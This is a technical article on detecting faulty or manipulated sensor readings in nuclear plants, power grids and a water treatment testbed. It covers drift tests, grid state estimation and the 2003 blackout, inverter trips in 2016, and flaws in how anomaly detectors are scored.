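Engineers often choose the bandwidth that gives the smallest errors on healthy data the model has not seen. At 97%, this method would favour h = 5, which has the worst spillover of the three. The Tennessee researchers therefore also add artificial drifts to test data and measure how much of each drift leaks into the expected values. In one simulated test with four signals, most of them weakly related, 62% to 84% of a drift leaked into the drifting sensor's own expected value. At 84%, a 3-point drift would leave a residual of about half a point. The researchers expected much better results from closely related plant sensors.

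### Turning residuals into an alarm

Noise makes every residual jump about, so a single large one proves little. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds up the evidence from one reading to the next. It compares two explanations: that the residuals vary around zero, or that they vary around a shifted value M. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each new residual r adds

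(M/σ²) × (r − M/2)

to a running total. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable r is under the shift than without it. A residual above M/2 raises the total and one below M/2 lowers it.

The user chooses α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and β, the acceptable chance of missing a real shift. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] and accepts the sensor as healthy when it falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. In the NRC study's example, α = 5% and β = 10%, so the limits are 2.89 and −2.25.

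Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and engineers want to detect a shift of 2 points. Each residual r then adds 0.5 × (r − 1) to the running total. If the drifted feedwater sensor gives residuals of 1.9, 4.1, 0.7 and 3.9, the total is 0.45, 2.00, 1.85 and then 3.30, and the alarm comes on the fourth reading. A matching test for downward shifts counts a residual below −1 as evidence of a fault. The spillover of −0.36 is above that limit, so it doesn't count. With h = 5 and a drift of 4 points, however, the spillover would be −1.24, and the two healthy sensors would eventually set off alarms too. The drifted sensor would still have the largest residual, so engineers would check it first.

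The 5% false-alarm rate applies to every decision. On these settings, a healthy sensor gets a new decision about every four readings, so it would cause a false alarm roughly once in 80 readings. With a reading every ten minutes, that is about every 13 hours for each sensor. To make false alarms rarer, a plant would have to set α far lower, and real alarms would then take longer.

The test also shows only that the residuals have shifted, not how far the sensor has drifted. For safety instruments, the Tennessee researchers therefore prefer to smooth the residual, draw a 95% uncertainty band around it, and flag the sensor when the band reaches the drift limit. Smoothing is fairly safe because drift is slow.

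### Results on plant data

The researchers tried this on 13 sensors from the steam system of a working reactor. The kernel model's uncertainty ranged from 0.05% of the normal reading for a steam pressure sensor to 0.93% for a steam flow sensor. With a drift limit of 1%, the steam flow sensor could drift by less than 0.1% before someone had to investigate it, while the pressure sensor could drift by almost 1%.

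They then added an artificial drift to a feedwater flow sensor, growing steadily from zero to 1% over 200 readings. The method flagged it consistently from about the 105th reading, when the drift was about 0.5%. That is early enough to be useful, but the test was easy because all the data came from about two weeks of steady operation.

Commercial systems have also found real faults. One at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona detected a failed temperature sensor and a failed seal on a reactor coolant pump.

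### Drifts it misses and faults it invents

The pump seal was a real change in the plant, and a residual alone cannot distinguish that from a bad sensor. The same three-sensor model, with h = 3, shows this and two other weaknesses:

| Situation | True values | Readings | Expected value for each sensor | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor drifts | 95, 95, 95 | 98, 95, 95 | 95.4 | 2.6, −0.4, −0.4 |
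| Feedwater flow really rises | 98, 95, 95 | 98, 95, 95 | 95.4 | 2.6, −0.4, −0.4 |
| All three sensors drift together | 95, 95, 95 | 98, 98, 98 | 98.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| The plant runs at a power absent from the stored states | 85, 85, 85 | 85, 85, 85 | 90.0 | −5.0, −5.0, −5.0 |

The first two rows are identical from the readings onward, so someone has to look at other evidence, such as a second flow sensor or the pump itself, before deciding the instrument is at fault. Recalibrating a good sensor until it matched the model would hide a real problem with the plant.

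The shared drift leaves only small residuals, and they point in the wrong direction. A healthy plant at 98% would produce the same numbers. Plants can guard against shared drift by manually calibrating at least one sensor from each redundant group at every outage. Sizewell B, in England, does this, and otherwise calibrates only the transmitters that its monitoring has flagged.

In the last row all the sensors are correct, but a weighted average can never fall below the lowest stored value. This is less of a problem in reactors, which spend most of their time near full power, than in plants that often change their output. Seasonal changes and equipment repairs can still create unfamiliar conditions. A monitoring system from Norway's Halden research reactor project measures how far the current state is from the states it has learned, so staff know when to distrust its estimates. In the example,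 the nearest stored state is 8.7 points away, compared with 3.0 when one sensor drifts.

The stored data can also be wrong. If a sensor had already drifted when engineers recorded the "healthy" states, the model treats the error as normal. In the third volume of the study, Hines, Garvey and colleagues (2008) tested models trained on drifting, stuck and erratic signals, as well as models run under conditions outside their training data.

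### The NRC's fourteen conditions

In 1998 EPRI asked the NRC to let plants use on-line monitoring instead of calibrating every sensor at every outage. Each fuel cycle, staff would still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group and any sensor the software flagged, but a given sensor could go up to eight years between calibrations.

According to the first volume of the NRC study, the NRC objected that monitoring during steady operation tests an instrument at only one point, which may be far from the trip point, whereas a technician tests it over its whole range. The NRC also objected that the model's estimate is less accurate than a calibration standard, that nobody can trace the estimate's accuracy to such a standard, and that technicians would have fewer chances to notice physical damage.

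In 2000 the NRC accepted the general idea and attached 14 conditions for plants that wanted to use it. Several concern uncertainty, requiring plants to account for the model's errors, add an allowance for monitoring at a single operating point, and show with high confidence that a sensor in the acceptable zone has drifted no further than the trip calculations assume. A sensor outside that zone needs calibration at the next outage. If it passes a second limit, which must appear in the plant's licence documents, the plant must declare it inoperable. Sensors that always operate near the top or bottom of their range are normally excluded.

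The method must also distinguish instrument drift from real changes in the plant, or the plant must have procedures to compensate if it can't. To protect the existing safety systems, the monitoring equipment must be isolated from the safety instruments, other defences against instrument failure must stay in place, and the new calculations must not undermine the safety analysis. The remaining conditions cover quality control of the software and equipment, and require a full test with known signals before first use and before each scheduled check.

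The conditions are strict but mostly sensible, since eight years is a long time to rely on a model. The NRC had objections but concluded that monitoring gave more assurance overall than calibration once per outage, because monitoring could find a bad sensor between outages.

### Approval, and the position of machine learning

The industry found a few of the conditions too restrictive and expensive, according to the US Department of Energy's *AMS Corporation* (2018). The department funded Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), which sells calibration monitoring, to work with the NRC on a solution. AMS (2020) started from the premise that transmitters do not drift enough to need calibration every fuel cycle. When the NRC asked how the company's proposal dealt with one of the 14 conditions, AMS replied that it was offering an alternative to EPRI's method.

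In August 2021 the NRC accepted the AMS method for pressure, level and flow transmitters. AMS has since reported licence changes for six reactors and applications for 11 more. AMS, the vendor, estimates that a typical reactor with four cooling loops can avoid about 100 calibrations per fuel cycle. It describes the method as statistical analysis of readings stored in the plant computer, so the approval is weak evidence of whether the NRC would accept a neural network for the same job.

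According to the NRC study, the NRC as of 2007 considered neural networks inherently nondeterministic and too unpredictable for important safety functions such as calibration monitoring. "Nondeterministic" is a slightly odd objection, because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. Training starts from random settings, however, so two networks trained on the same data can give different answers. A stronger reason for caution is that, in the study's plant test, the neural network's 95% uncertainty bands contained the estimated true value only 26% of the time, compared with 88% for kernel regression. The researchers attributed the shortfalls partly to errors in their estimates of the true values, but that would not explain why the neural network did so much worse.

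Two later papers address the same weaknesses. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) uses a neural network to find several anomalies at once and show when each occurred. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (2026) handles unfamiliar operating states by updating models while the plant runs, subject to validation. Some such check is essential, because if a model keeps learning from a slowly drifting sensor, its predictions will start to follow the drift.

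*Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) estimates conditions in places where no instrument can go. Its tests include adding the same bias, up to 10% of the normal range, to every input. Shared drift is a particular problem for a virtual sensor because its location has no physical reading to compare with the estimate.

Most recent AI adoption at US nuclear plants has little to do with instruments. Most of the country's 94 reactors have adopted AI tools this year, mainly for searching records and preparing documents, according to an IEEE Spectrum report summarised by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*. The head of one supplier, Atomic Canyon, does not expect AI to make operating decisions even in the long term. The NRC is also rewriting its AI strategy, but the plans described in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate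 its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* are about helping staff find information and spend less time on administration.

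## Power grids: measurements tested against a network model

Kernel regression in a nuclear plant predicts each reading from records of past operation. Grid operators can check readings against physics instead, because the voltages in a network determine how much power flows along every line. This check works even in conditions that have never occurred on the grid before, as long as the computer's model correctly shows which lines are connected. In the American Midwest on 14 August 2003, the model showed the wrong connections in the hours before one of the largest blackouts in North American history.

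### Fitting the voltages to the meters

Engineers call a point where lines, generators or customers connect a bus. The voltage at every bus rises and falls in a wave, and power flows from a bus whose wave is ahead to one whose wave is behind. For high-voltage lines, a good approximation is

P = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

where P is the power on the line, θ₁ and θ₂ are the positions of the two waves as angles, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The size and angle of the voltage at every bus make up the state of the grid. Anyone who knows the state can calculate every flow. State estimation works in the other direction, from measured flows and voltages back to the state.

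Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues (2025), in *JuliaGrid*, describe the steps. The software first uses the reported positions of circuit breakers to work out which lines are live. It checks whether the measurements are enough to determine the state, and fills any gaps with assumed values. Then it looks for the state x that makes this sum as small as possible:

J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a meter's measurement, hᵢ(x) is what the meter should read if the state is x, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its normal errors. The difference zᵢ − hᵢ(x) is the residual. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight, so engineers call the method weighted least squares.

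Suppose three meters on one line read 100, 101 and 130 MW, and each meter's error has a standard deviation of 2 MW. The only unknown is the flow. Since the standard deviations are equal, the readings get equal weight, and the best estimate is their average, 110.3 MW.

| Reading (MW) | Residual | Contribution to J | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10.3 | 26.7 | 6.3 |
| 101 | −9.3 | 21.8 | 5.7 |
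| 130 | 19.7 | 96.7 | 12.0 |
| Total | | 145.2 | |

The chi-square test checks whether J is too large for random error to explain. If m healthy meters measure n unknowns, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Three meters and one unknown give two degrees of freedom, and J would then exceed 9.2 only once in 100 times if the meters were healthy. A value of 145 shows that something is wrong but not which meter is faulty.

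To find the faulty meter, the software divides each residual by the standard deviation that residual would have if all the meters were working correctly. This is smaller than the meter's own standard deviation, because each meter's reading shifts the estimate towards itself. In the example it is 2 × √(1 − 1/3), or 1.63 MW, and dividing the residuals by it gives the last column. A common limit for the result is 3, which *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) also uses.

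The bad reading skews the estimate enough to push all three meters past that limit, although only one is faulty. The software therefore removes only the meter with the largest normalised residual and starts again. The new estimate is 100.5 MW, and J falls to 0.1, below the limit of 6.6 for one degree of freedom. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (Jovicic and Hug, 2020) describes an alternative that corrects the bad reading instead of deleting it. For these meters, the correction subtracts 1.5 times the residual from 130, which also gives 100.5.

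### Spare meters and stated accuracy

Identifying the bad meter took three meters. Two would have revealed a disagreement but not which meter was wrong, as with the two vanes on the 737 MAX. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) gives the general rule for whole networks that n meters are enough to calculate n unknowns, and only meters beyond those n protect against random errors. Spare meters can check a line's flow by measuring it at the line's other end or by measuring the flows on all the other lines at the same bus.

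The result also depends on how accurate engineers believe each meter is. If the third meter had a standard deviation of 10 MW, the estimate would be 101.1 MW, J would be 8.7 and the largest normalised residual would be 2.9. A reading 29 MW above the other two would then pass both tests. That is reasonable, since such a poor meter might well be that far off, but an engineer who enters too large a standard deviation weakens the check.

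Another way to limit the effect of a bad reading is to minimise the sum of the absolute residuals instead of the sum of their squares. With these three meters, the estimate is then the middle reading, 101 MW, and nobody has to remove the bad one. This method takes more computation, and Jovicic and Hug note that it is vulnerable to errors in certain influential measurements.

Large grids make both tests harder to use. On a simulated network with 70,000 buses and 577,242 measurements, a program by Cosovic and colleagues found the largest normalised residual in 1.2 seconds. But random error alone pushes about 0.27% of healthy meters past the limit of 3, which would be nearly 1,600 meters on that network. Raising the limit to 5 would cut this to about one false alarm in three runs. The chi-square test, by contrast, becomes less sensitive. Healthy meters on that network would give a J of about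 437,000, and the 99% limit would be about 2,200 higher. A single meter as bad as the one in the example adds only 145, so the test would miss it. Testing smaller areas separately would restore some of the sensitivity.

Removing one meter per round, the usual procedure, is also slow when many are wrong. *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification* (Ghassempour Aghamolki, Miao and Fan, 2018) describes a test on a 1,354-bus network in which a tenth of the power measurements were made 20% too high. The usual procedure ran for an hour on a modest PC without reaching an answer. The paper's method, which estimates the state and the errors together, took 28 minutes and was far more accurate, though a control centre that wants an answer every five minutes would need a much faster computer.

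The main limit of residual tests is that they cannot detect errors that agree with one another and with the network model, because such errors leave no residual. More computing power does not remove this limit.

The defence is to obtain some measurements independently. If a control centre secures enough meters to determine the grid's state from those alone, every other reading has to agree with them. Phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current angles directly and use satellite time to synchronise their readings, can provide some of these independent measurements. Jovicic and Hug considered them too expensive to cover a whole grid in the foreseeable future, so a utility has to choose where they matter most. An operator who doubts a reading from a line shared with a neighbouring utility can also telephone that utility, which has its own meters on the line.

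### A wrong map: 14 August 2003

*pandapower* (2017), which presents another open-source grid program, points out that a large J can also mean the meters are right and the map of the network is wrong. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and together carry 200 MW, so the model puts 100 MW on each. If one line disconnects and nobody updates the map, the meters will correctly read 0 and 200 MW, but the estimate for each line will still be 100 MW. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 2 MW, J is 5,000. Deleting either meter's reading would make the model fit the remaining one perfectly, but the estimates would wrongly put both lines at 0 or both at 200 MW.

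The equations for a real grid are nonlinear, and the software solves them by repeated approximation. A wrong map can prevent it from reaching any acceptable solution. This happened to the Midwest ISO (MISO), the organisation that oversaw the reliability of several utilities' grids, including that of FirstEnergy in northern Ohio. The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the afternoon:

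| Time | MISO's state estimator | FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | Gives a bad fit, because the map shows a disconnected line as live | |
| 13:00 | Works again, but only when someone runs it by hand | |
| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and disconnects; the map still shows it as live | |
| 14:14 | | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:40 | Staff restore automatic runs, and the estimator fails | |
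| 14:41–14:54 | | The main alarm server fails, then its backup |
| 15:05 | | The first of several major lines touches a tree and disconnects, without an alarm |
| 15:29 | A telephone call leads to the correct line status | |
| 16:04 | Back in full automatic operation | |
| 16:06 | | The loss of another major line starts the uncontrolled blackout |

Both entries in the map were wrong because nobody had yet set up the automatic link that should have sent those lines' status to the estimator. While fixing the noon problem, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. At 15:09 an engineer suspected the southern Ohio line, but an operator wrongly said it was in service. The engineer spent 20 more minutes trying to make the model fit the measurements with the line switched on. Then the operator rang PJM, the neighbouring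 organisation responsible for that line, and learned that it had tripped.

MISO needed the estimator because other software used its output to calculate which lines would overload if one more line or generator failed. A large FirstEnergy generator had shut down at 13:31. According to the Task Force's simulations, after the first major line was lost at 15:05, the system could no longer withstand some further failures without overloads. MISO could not run its own calculation in time to warn anyone.

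FirstEnergy's operators had less excuse to be surprised, since most of their measurements were still arriving and still correct. Their alarm program had stalled, and nothing was set up to alert them when it failed. They could have scanned the screens by hand, but they didn't know they needed to. When the main server failed, the backup took over the stalled program too and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts kept drawing a straight line at the last valid value, like the stuck gauge at Buncefield, and there is no sign that any operator noticed.

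The company's computer staff received automatic messages about the failed servers but did not tell the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server and confirmed that its programs were running. No alarms were reaching the operators, but the staff did not check with them.

People outside FirstEnergy could see parts of the problem. AEP, a neighbouring utility, had its own meters on a shared line and called FirstEnergy at 14:32 to say that the line had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it, and its operators discounted this and later calls because they relied on their outdated picture of the grid. MISO's screens also showed alarms from FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. By about 15:46, when the utilities had begun to understand the danger, the only possible remedy was to cut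 off at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

The Task Force puts most of the blame on FirstEnergy's computer failures and on the trees. The southern Ohio line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because it caused MISO's estimator to fail. A working estimator might have produced a warning an hour earlier, but someone would still have had to convince operators who were dismissing phone calls. A lesson that is easier to apply is that a failed fit deserves the same response as an alarm, since one call to PJM at 14:40 would probably have saved MISO 49 minutes.

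### The Blue Cut fire: a frequency that never existed

MISO's staff had hours to find a wrong entry in a map. Solar inverters, the electronics that convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current, may act on a reading within milliseconds. On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire burned beneath a group of major power lines in Southern California and caused 15 short circuits. At 11:45 am one of them led to the loss of 1,178 MW of solar power, although it had not cut off any solar plant from the grid. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), by the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, traces the loss to three causes:

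| Approximate loss | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 700 MW | Inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped | Wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency, and two on high |
| 450 MW | The voltage fell below 90% of normal and inverters paused their output | Resume full output within five seconds |
| 100 MW | Inverters tripped on excess current while pausing | Manufacturers were still looking for the cause |

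North American grids run at 60 Hz. The true frequency that day never fell below 59.867 Hz, and the missing solar power caused part of that dip. The inverters got the frequency wrong because they calculated it from how quickly the voltage wave advances. A short circuit can shift the wave suddenly, and the calculation treats the shift as a change of speed.

The inverters were set to trip after 10 milliseconds at or below 57 Hz, and a simplified calculation shows how small a shift in the wave can produce that reading. A 60 Hz wave advances 216 degrees in 10 milliseconds. If a fault sets it back by 11 degrees in that time, it advances only 205 degrees, as a 57 Hz wave would. Averaged over a tenth of a second, the same shift gives 59.7 Hz, and over five seconds its effect almost disappears. The grid's own protection disconnected the damaged line after about 42 milliseconds, so the distortion was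 brief.

Manufacturers chose that setting partly because they misread a rule. NERC's standard for the western grid listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below. The entry was meant to show where a generator was allowed to disconnect, but many manufacturers believed it required their inverters to disconnect. Because so many plants used the same setting, one short circuit could trip them all, and each plant that disconnected lowered the real frequency a little further. The grid operator and the local utility found eleven events of this general kind between August 2016 and May 2017.

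### How long to wait before acting

A protective device that waits for more evidence makes fewer false trips, but it acts later when the danger is real. Requiring a reading to persist filters out errors in roughly the same way as voting among several sensors. The right delay depends on how quickly the harm grows. A short circuit can wreck equipment or start a fire, so line protection has to act within a few hundredths of a second, even if that causes some false trips. Low frequency mainly endangers spinning turbines, so an inverter, which has no turbine blades, can wait five seconds with little risk of damage.

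The 2016 standard already followed this logic for moderate deviations. In the western grid, a generator had to stay connected for at least three minutes at 59.4 Hz, 30 seconds at 58.4, 7.5 seconds at 57.8 and three quarters of a second at 57.3. At 57.0, it could disconnect immediately. A shorter wait for a worse reading is sensible if the reading is true, but the most extreme readings are the most likely to be false. A real fall of 3 Hz in 10 milliseconds would be a rate of 300 Hz a second, while the loss of 1,178 MW changed the western grid's frequency by about an eighth of a hertz. A rate-of-change check could have rejected the reading without a long delay. NERC recommended a minimum delay, filtering of the frequency signal, or both.

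Another option is to make mistakes easy to reverse. An inverter that trips normally stays off for about five minutes, whereas one that pauses can return within seconds. NERC therefore considered tripping more harmful, and the manufacturer of the inverters that had tripped on frequency agreed to shorten their restart time to 150 seconds. The inverters that paused during the Blue Cut fire took about two minutes to return to full output, so NERC asked for this to take five seconds instead. Its simulations showed that a single fault could make inverters with a combined output of about 7,200 MW pause at once. If they all returned slowly, the frequency could fall far enough for automatic equipment to start cutting off customers.

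### New rules for staying connected

The longer delay dealt with one kind of false trip, but the wider problem continued. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from WECC, the body responsible for reliability in the western grid, analyses four events in 2024. In three of them, the grid lost 1,046, 532 and 698 MW of solar, wind or battery power. As in 2016, the grid's protection had cleared every initial fault correctly.

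In July 2025 the US regulator FERC approved a separate standard for plants that use inverters, NERC's *PRC-029-1*, in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025). The standard requires owners to design and operate each plant so that it stays connected and keeps performing through any disturbance within a defined zone of voltage and frequency. This makes confusion less likely than in 2016, when the rule governed protection settings and manufacturers had to infer what the plant should do. Exceptions include cases where the plant has to disconnect to clear a fault or the voltage goes beyond an accepted hardware limit.

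The hardware exception could be large. In 2017 one manufacturer told NERC that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. Some other manufacturers had gone out of business. Owners had until October 2026 to complete the first evaluations of their plants' designs, according to the *January 27 2026 Meeting Recap* (2026) from ESIG, an association of grid engineers.

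### Learned estimators

Researchers are also training neural networks to estimate the state of a grid. Most use graph neural networks, in which each bus exchanges information with the buses it connects to. These are most attractive for local distribution grids, which often have too few meters for least squares to work without assumed values. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports that some of these networks build in the equations of power flow and outperform conventional neural networks on large systems. The main open problem it identifies, familiar from 2003, is that nobody can yet guarantee how these networks will behave when the map of the grid is wrong, the data are bad or conditions differ from those in training.

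*Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) measured how bad data affects a neural network that estimates the state of a standard 118-bus test grid. Corrupting between 10% and 50% of the inputs raised the estimation errors considerably. The errors stayed low when a separate statistical test found and corrected the bad inputs first, so the neural network still needed a conventional check on its inputs.

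An estimator that people can inspect may be less accurate. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) compared an interpretable design with a standard one on several simulated grids with changing connections and different numbers of meters. The interpretable design was less accurate, but it helped the researchers see when information from distant buses was useful.

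When MISO's estimator could not fit the measurements to its model of the grid, it failed visibly, which led an engineer to look for the line that was wrong in the model. A neural network lacks this advantage because it produces an estimate from whatever inputs it receives, even if the map of the grid is out of date. Control centres can recover much of that warning by putting the neural network's estimate into the grid equations and comparing the resulting flows with meter readings. On a grid with few meters, there may be little to compare them with.

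Learning systems that act on the grid are further from routine use than those that estimate its state. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that researchers test grid controllers mostly in simulation because testing on a real grid is dangerous, and that real-world trials are mainly in lower-risk settings such as building energy management. Some methods they review block any action that would break a physical limit. Su and colleagues caution that even a theoretical guarantee that a controller will respect a limit may fail on a real grid that differs from the simulated one.

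## A water treatment testbed: learned detectors of false readings

Control centres can check a meter on a power line against equations that hold for the whole grid. Water treatment plants are harder to describe with equations, because tanks, chemistry, filters and control logic all affect one another. But the plants record every reading, so researchers train models on these records and treat a large departure from a model's prediction as a possible fault or attack. Many researchers test their models on data from one small plant in Singapore.

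### Six stages and eleven days

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, purifies about 19 litres of water a minute. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes its six stages. Raw water collects in a tank, receives chemicals and passes through fine membranes. Ultraviolet lamps then destroy the remaining chlorine, reverse osmosis removes dissolved impurities, and the last stage stores the clean water. Each stage has its own controller. The plant has 25 sensors, which measure levels, flows, pressures and water chemistry, and 26 actuators, mostly pumps and valves.

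Starting in December 2015, the team ran the plant for 11 days without a break and recorded all 51 signals once a second. The plant ran normally for the first seven days. During the last four, the team staged 36 attacks by altering data on the plant's network, so that the controllers acted on false values. In one attack, the team raised the level reading for the tank that feeds the membranes to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller responded as if there were too much water and kept pumping while the real level fell below the low mark.

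The team staged the attacks, so it knew when each one began and which signal was false. Operators of ordinary plants rarely know this about their faults. But false values that someone substitutes over a network don't behave like readings from a sensor that slowly fouls, so a good score on SWaT is weak evidence that a detector would catch drift.

### From a prediction to an alarm

A prediction detector uses recent readings to estimate the next value of every signal. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, built typical examples using neural networks that take the last 50 readings as input and are trained only on data from normal operation. The detector squares the difference between each signal's predicted and actual values, averages the squares over all the signals, and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

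A reconstruction detector instead compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then expands them again. Suppose a pipe has a flow meter at each end and the two normally agree, so one number can describe both. If the meters read 10 and 14, the closest normal state is 12 and 12, and the residuals are −2 and 2. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such relationships in normal data with linear algebra, without a neural network.

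Like the sequential test in nuclear plants, some detectors add up the evidence over time. A common method keeps a running sum S for each sensor:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − k)

Here rₜ is the residual at time t and k is an allowance for ordinary error. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit. Suppose ordinary residuals are about 2 mm, k is 3 mm and the limit is 20 mm. A single residual of 15 mm raises S to 12 mm, after which S falls by about 1 mm every second. A steady residual of 5 mm adds 2 mm to S every second and sets off the alarm after 11 seconds.

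Engineers usually set the threshold using normal data that the model has not seen. Fung and colleagues chose a threshold that 0.05% of those readings exceeded. At one reading a second, about 43 readings would exceed it on an ordinary day.

Slow drift is hard for this kind of detector to catch. A level sensor that drifts by 1 cm an hour moves only 0.14 mm in 50 seconds, so a prediction based on the sensor's own recent readings drifts with it, and little residual accumulates. Modelling the signals together helps, because the drifting level no longer fits the flows and valve positions. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) found that combined models detected and located attacks more completely than separate models of each signal.

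### Which sensor is wrong

Residuals of −2 and 2 are not enough to tell which of the two flow meters is wrong. In a working plant, the false sensor may not even have the largest residual, because the controller reacts to the false reading and disturbs other signals. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection* reported that its network could almost always identify the attacked signal, but a detector described a year earlier in *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) gives reason for doubt. In one attack on a tank level reading, that detector took almost five minutes to raise an alarm and then listed two valves first.

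Fung and colleagues tested the claim on 156 manipulations from SWaT, its sister testbed for water distribution (WADI) and a simulated chemical plant. When their three neural networks raised an alarm, the manipulated signal had the largest residual in 24% to 39% of cases and one of the ten largest in about two thirds or slightly more. For two simpler detectors that modelled each signal separately, the manipulated signal ranked first in only 8% and 18% of cases.

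Timing explains part of this. In one SWaT attack, a false chemical reading caused the reverse osmosis stage to shut down. The error in that one signal was too small to push the plant-wide average over the threshold, so the alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after many other signals had changed. Large residuals identified false sensors better than they identified manipulated pumps and valves. When the analysis was timed to the start of the attack, which an operator would not know, the false sensor ranked on average within the top 16% of signals, about eighth out of 51.

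Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that in 14 of 36 SWaT attacks, the top three suspects included none of the true targets.

A list of suspect signals may still be useful if it is long enough to be reliable. Fung and colleagues showed sample lists to seven people who work with industrial control systems. The participants rated a list of ten signals 1.6 out of 5 for usefulness when it had a 40% chance of omitting the right one, and 4.3 when the chance was 5%. The survey was tiny, but it makes sense that people would rather check ten instruments than trust a shorter list that is often wrong.

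### Scores that reward guessing

Researchers usually score a detector second by second. Precision is the share of flagged seconds that belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack seconds that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

*Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that accumulated its residuals and caught nine of the ten attacks on SWaT's first stage, with four false alarms. The team then tested a different network on the whole plant and compared it with a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around normal data. The network raised fewer false alarms, the older method caught slightly more anomalies, and both had trouble with gradual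 changes. The older method's F1 rose from between 0.2 and 0.3 to almost 0.8 when the team rescaled the test data by its own average and spread. A live detector could not do that, because the average includes readings that have not arrived yet.

Later papers reported higher scores, partly because of a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any second of an attack, the rule counts every second of that attack as detected. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends this because a plant needs to know whether an anomaly occurred, regardless of how many times the detector's output passes the threshold. This fairly describes what operators need, but the rule also lets a detector raise its score by guessing.

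Suppose attacks last ten minutes each and fill 12% of the record, and a detector flags one second in a hundred at random. The chance that it misses all 600 seconds of an attack is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.2%, so the rule counts nearly all the attack time as detected. Only 1% of the normal seconds count as false alarms. The detector's precision is 0.93, its recall is almost 1, and its F1 is 0.96. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that random scores could match the best published methods under this rule. It also found that an untrained network did about as well as existing methods even without the rule.

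Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured the effect on SWaT:

| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | Plain F1 | F1 by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Anomaly Transformer (neural network) | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |
| GDN (neural network) | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
| TranAD (neural network) | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.425 |
| Distance to the nearest normal reading | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.372 |
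| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |
| Any signal outside its normal range | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.230 |

Random guessing has the highest score in the first column. Its plain score of 0.218 is what a detector would get by always sounding the alarm, and the range check scores only slightly higher. PCA, a method over a century old, has the best score in the other two columns. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained linear models to imitate the neural networks, and the imitation of GDN scored 0.808, compared with 0.810 for GDN itself. On this dataset, at least, the neural networks' extra complexity adds almost nothing. *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* (Sobonski and Roedig, 2024) also found that simple methods did very well on a simulated autoclave, and that changes in background conditions were a significant challenge.

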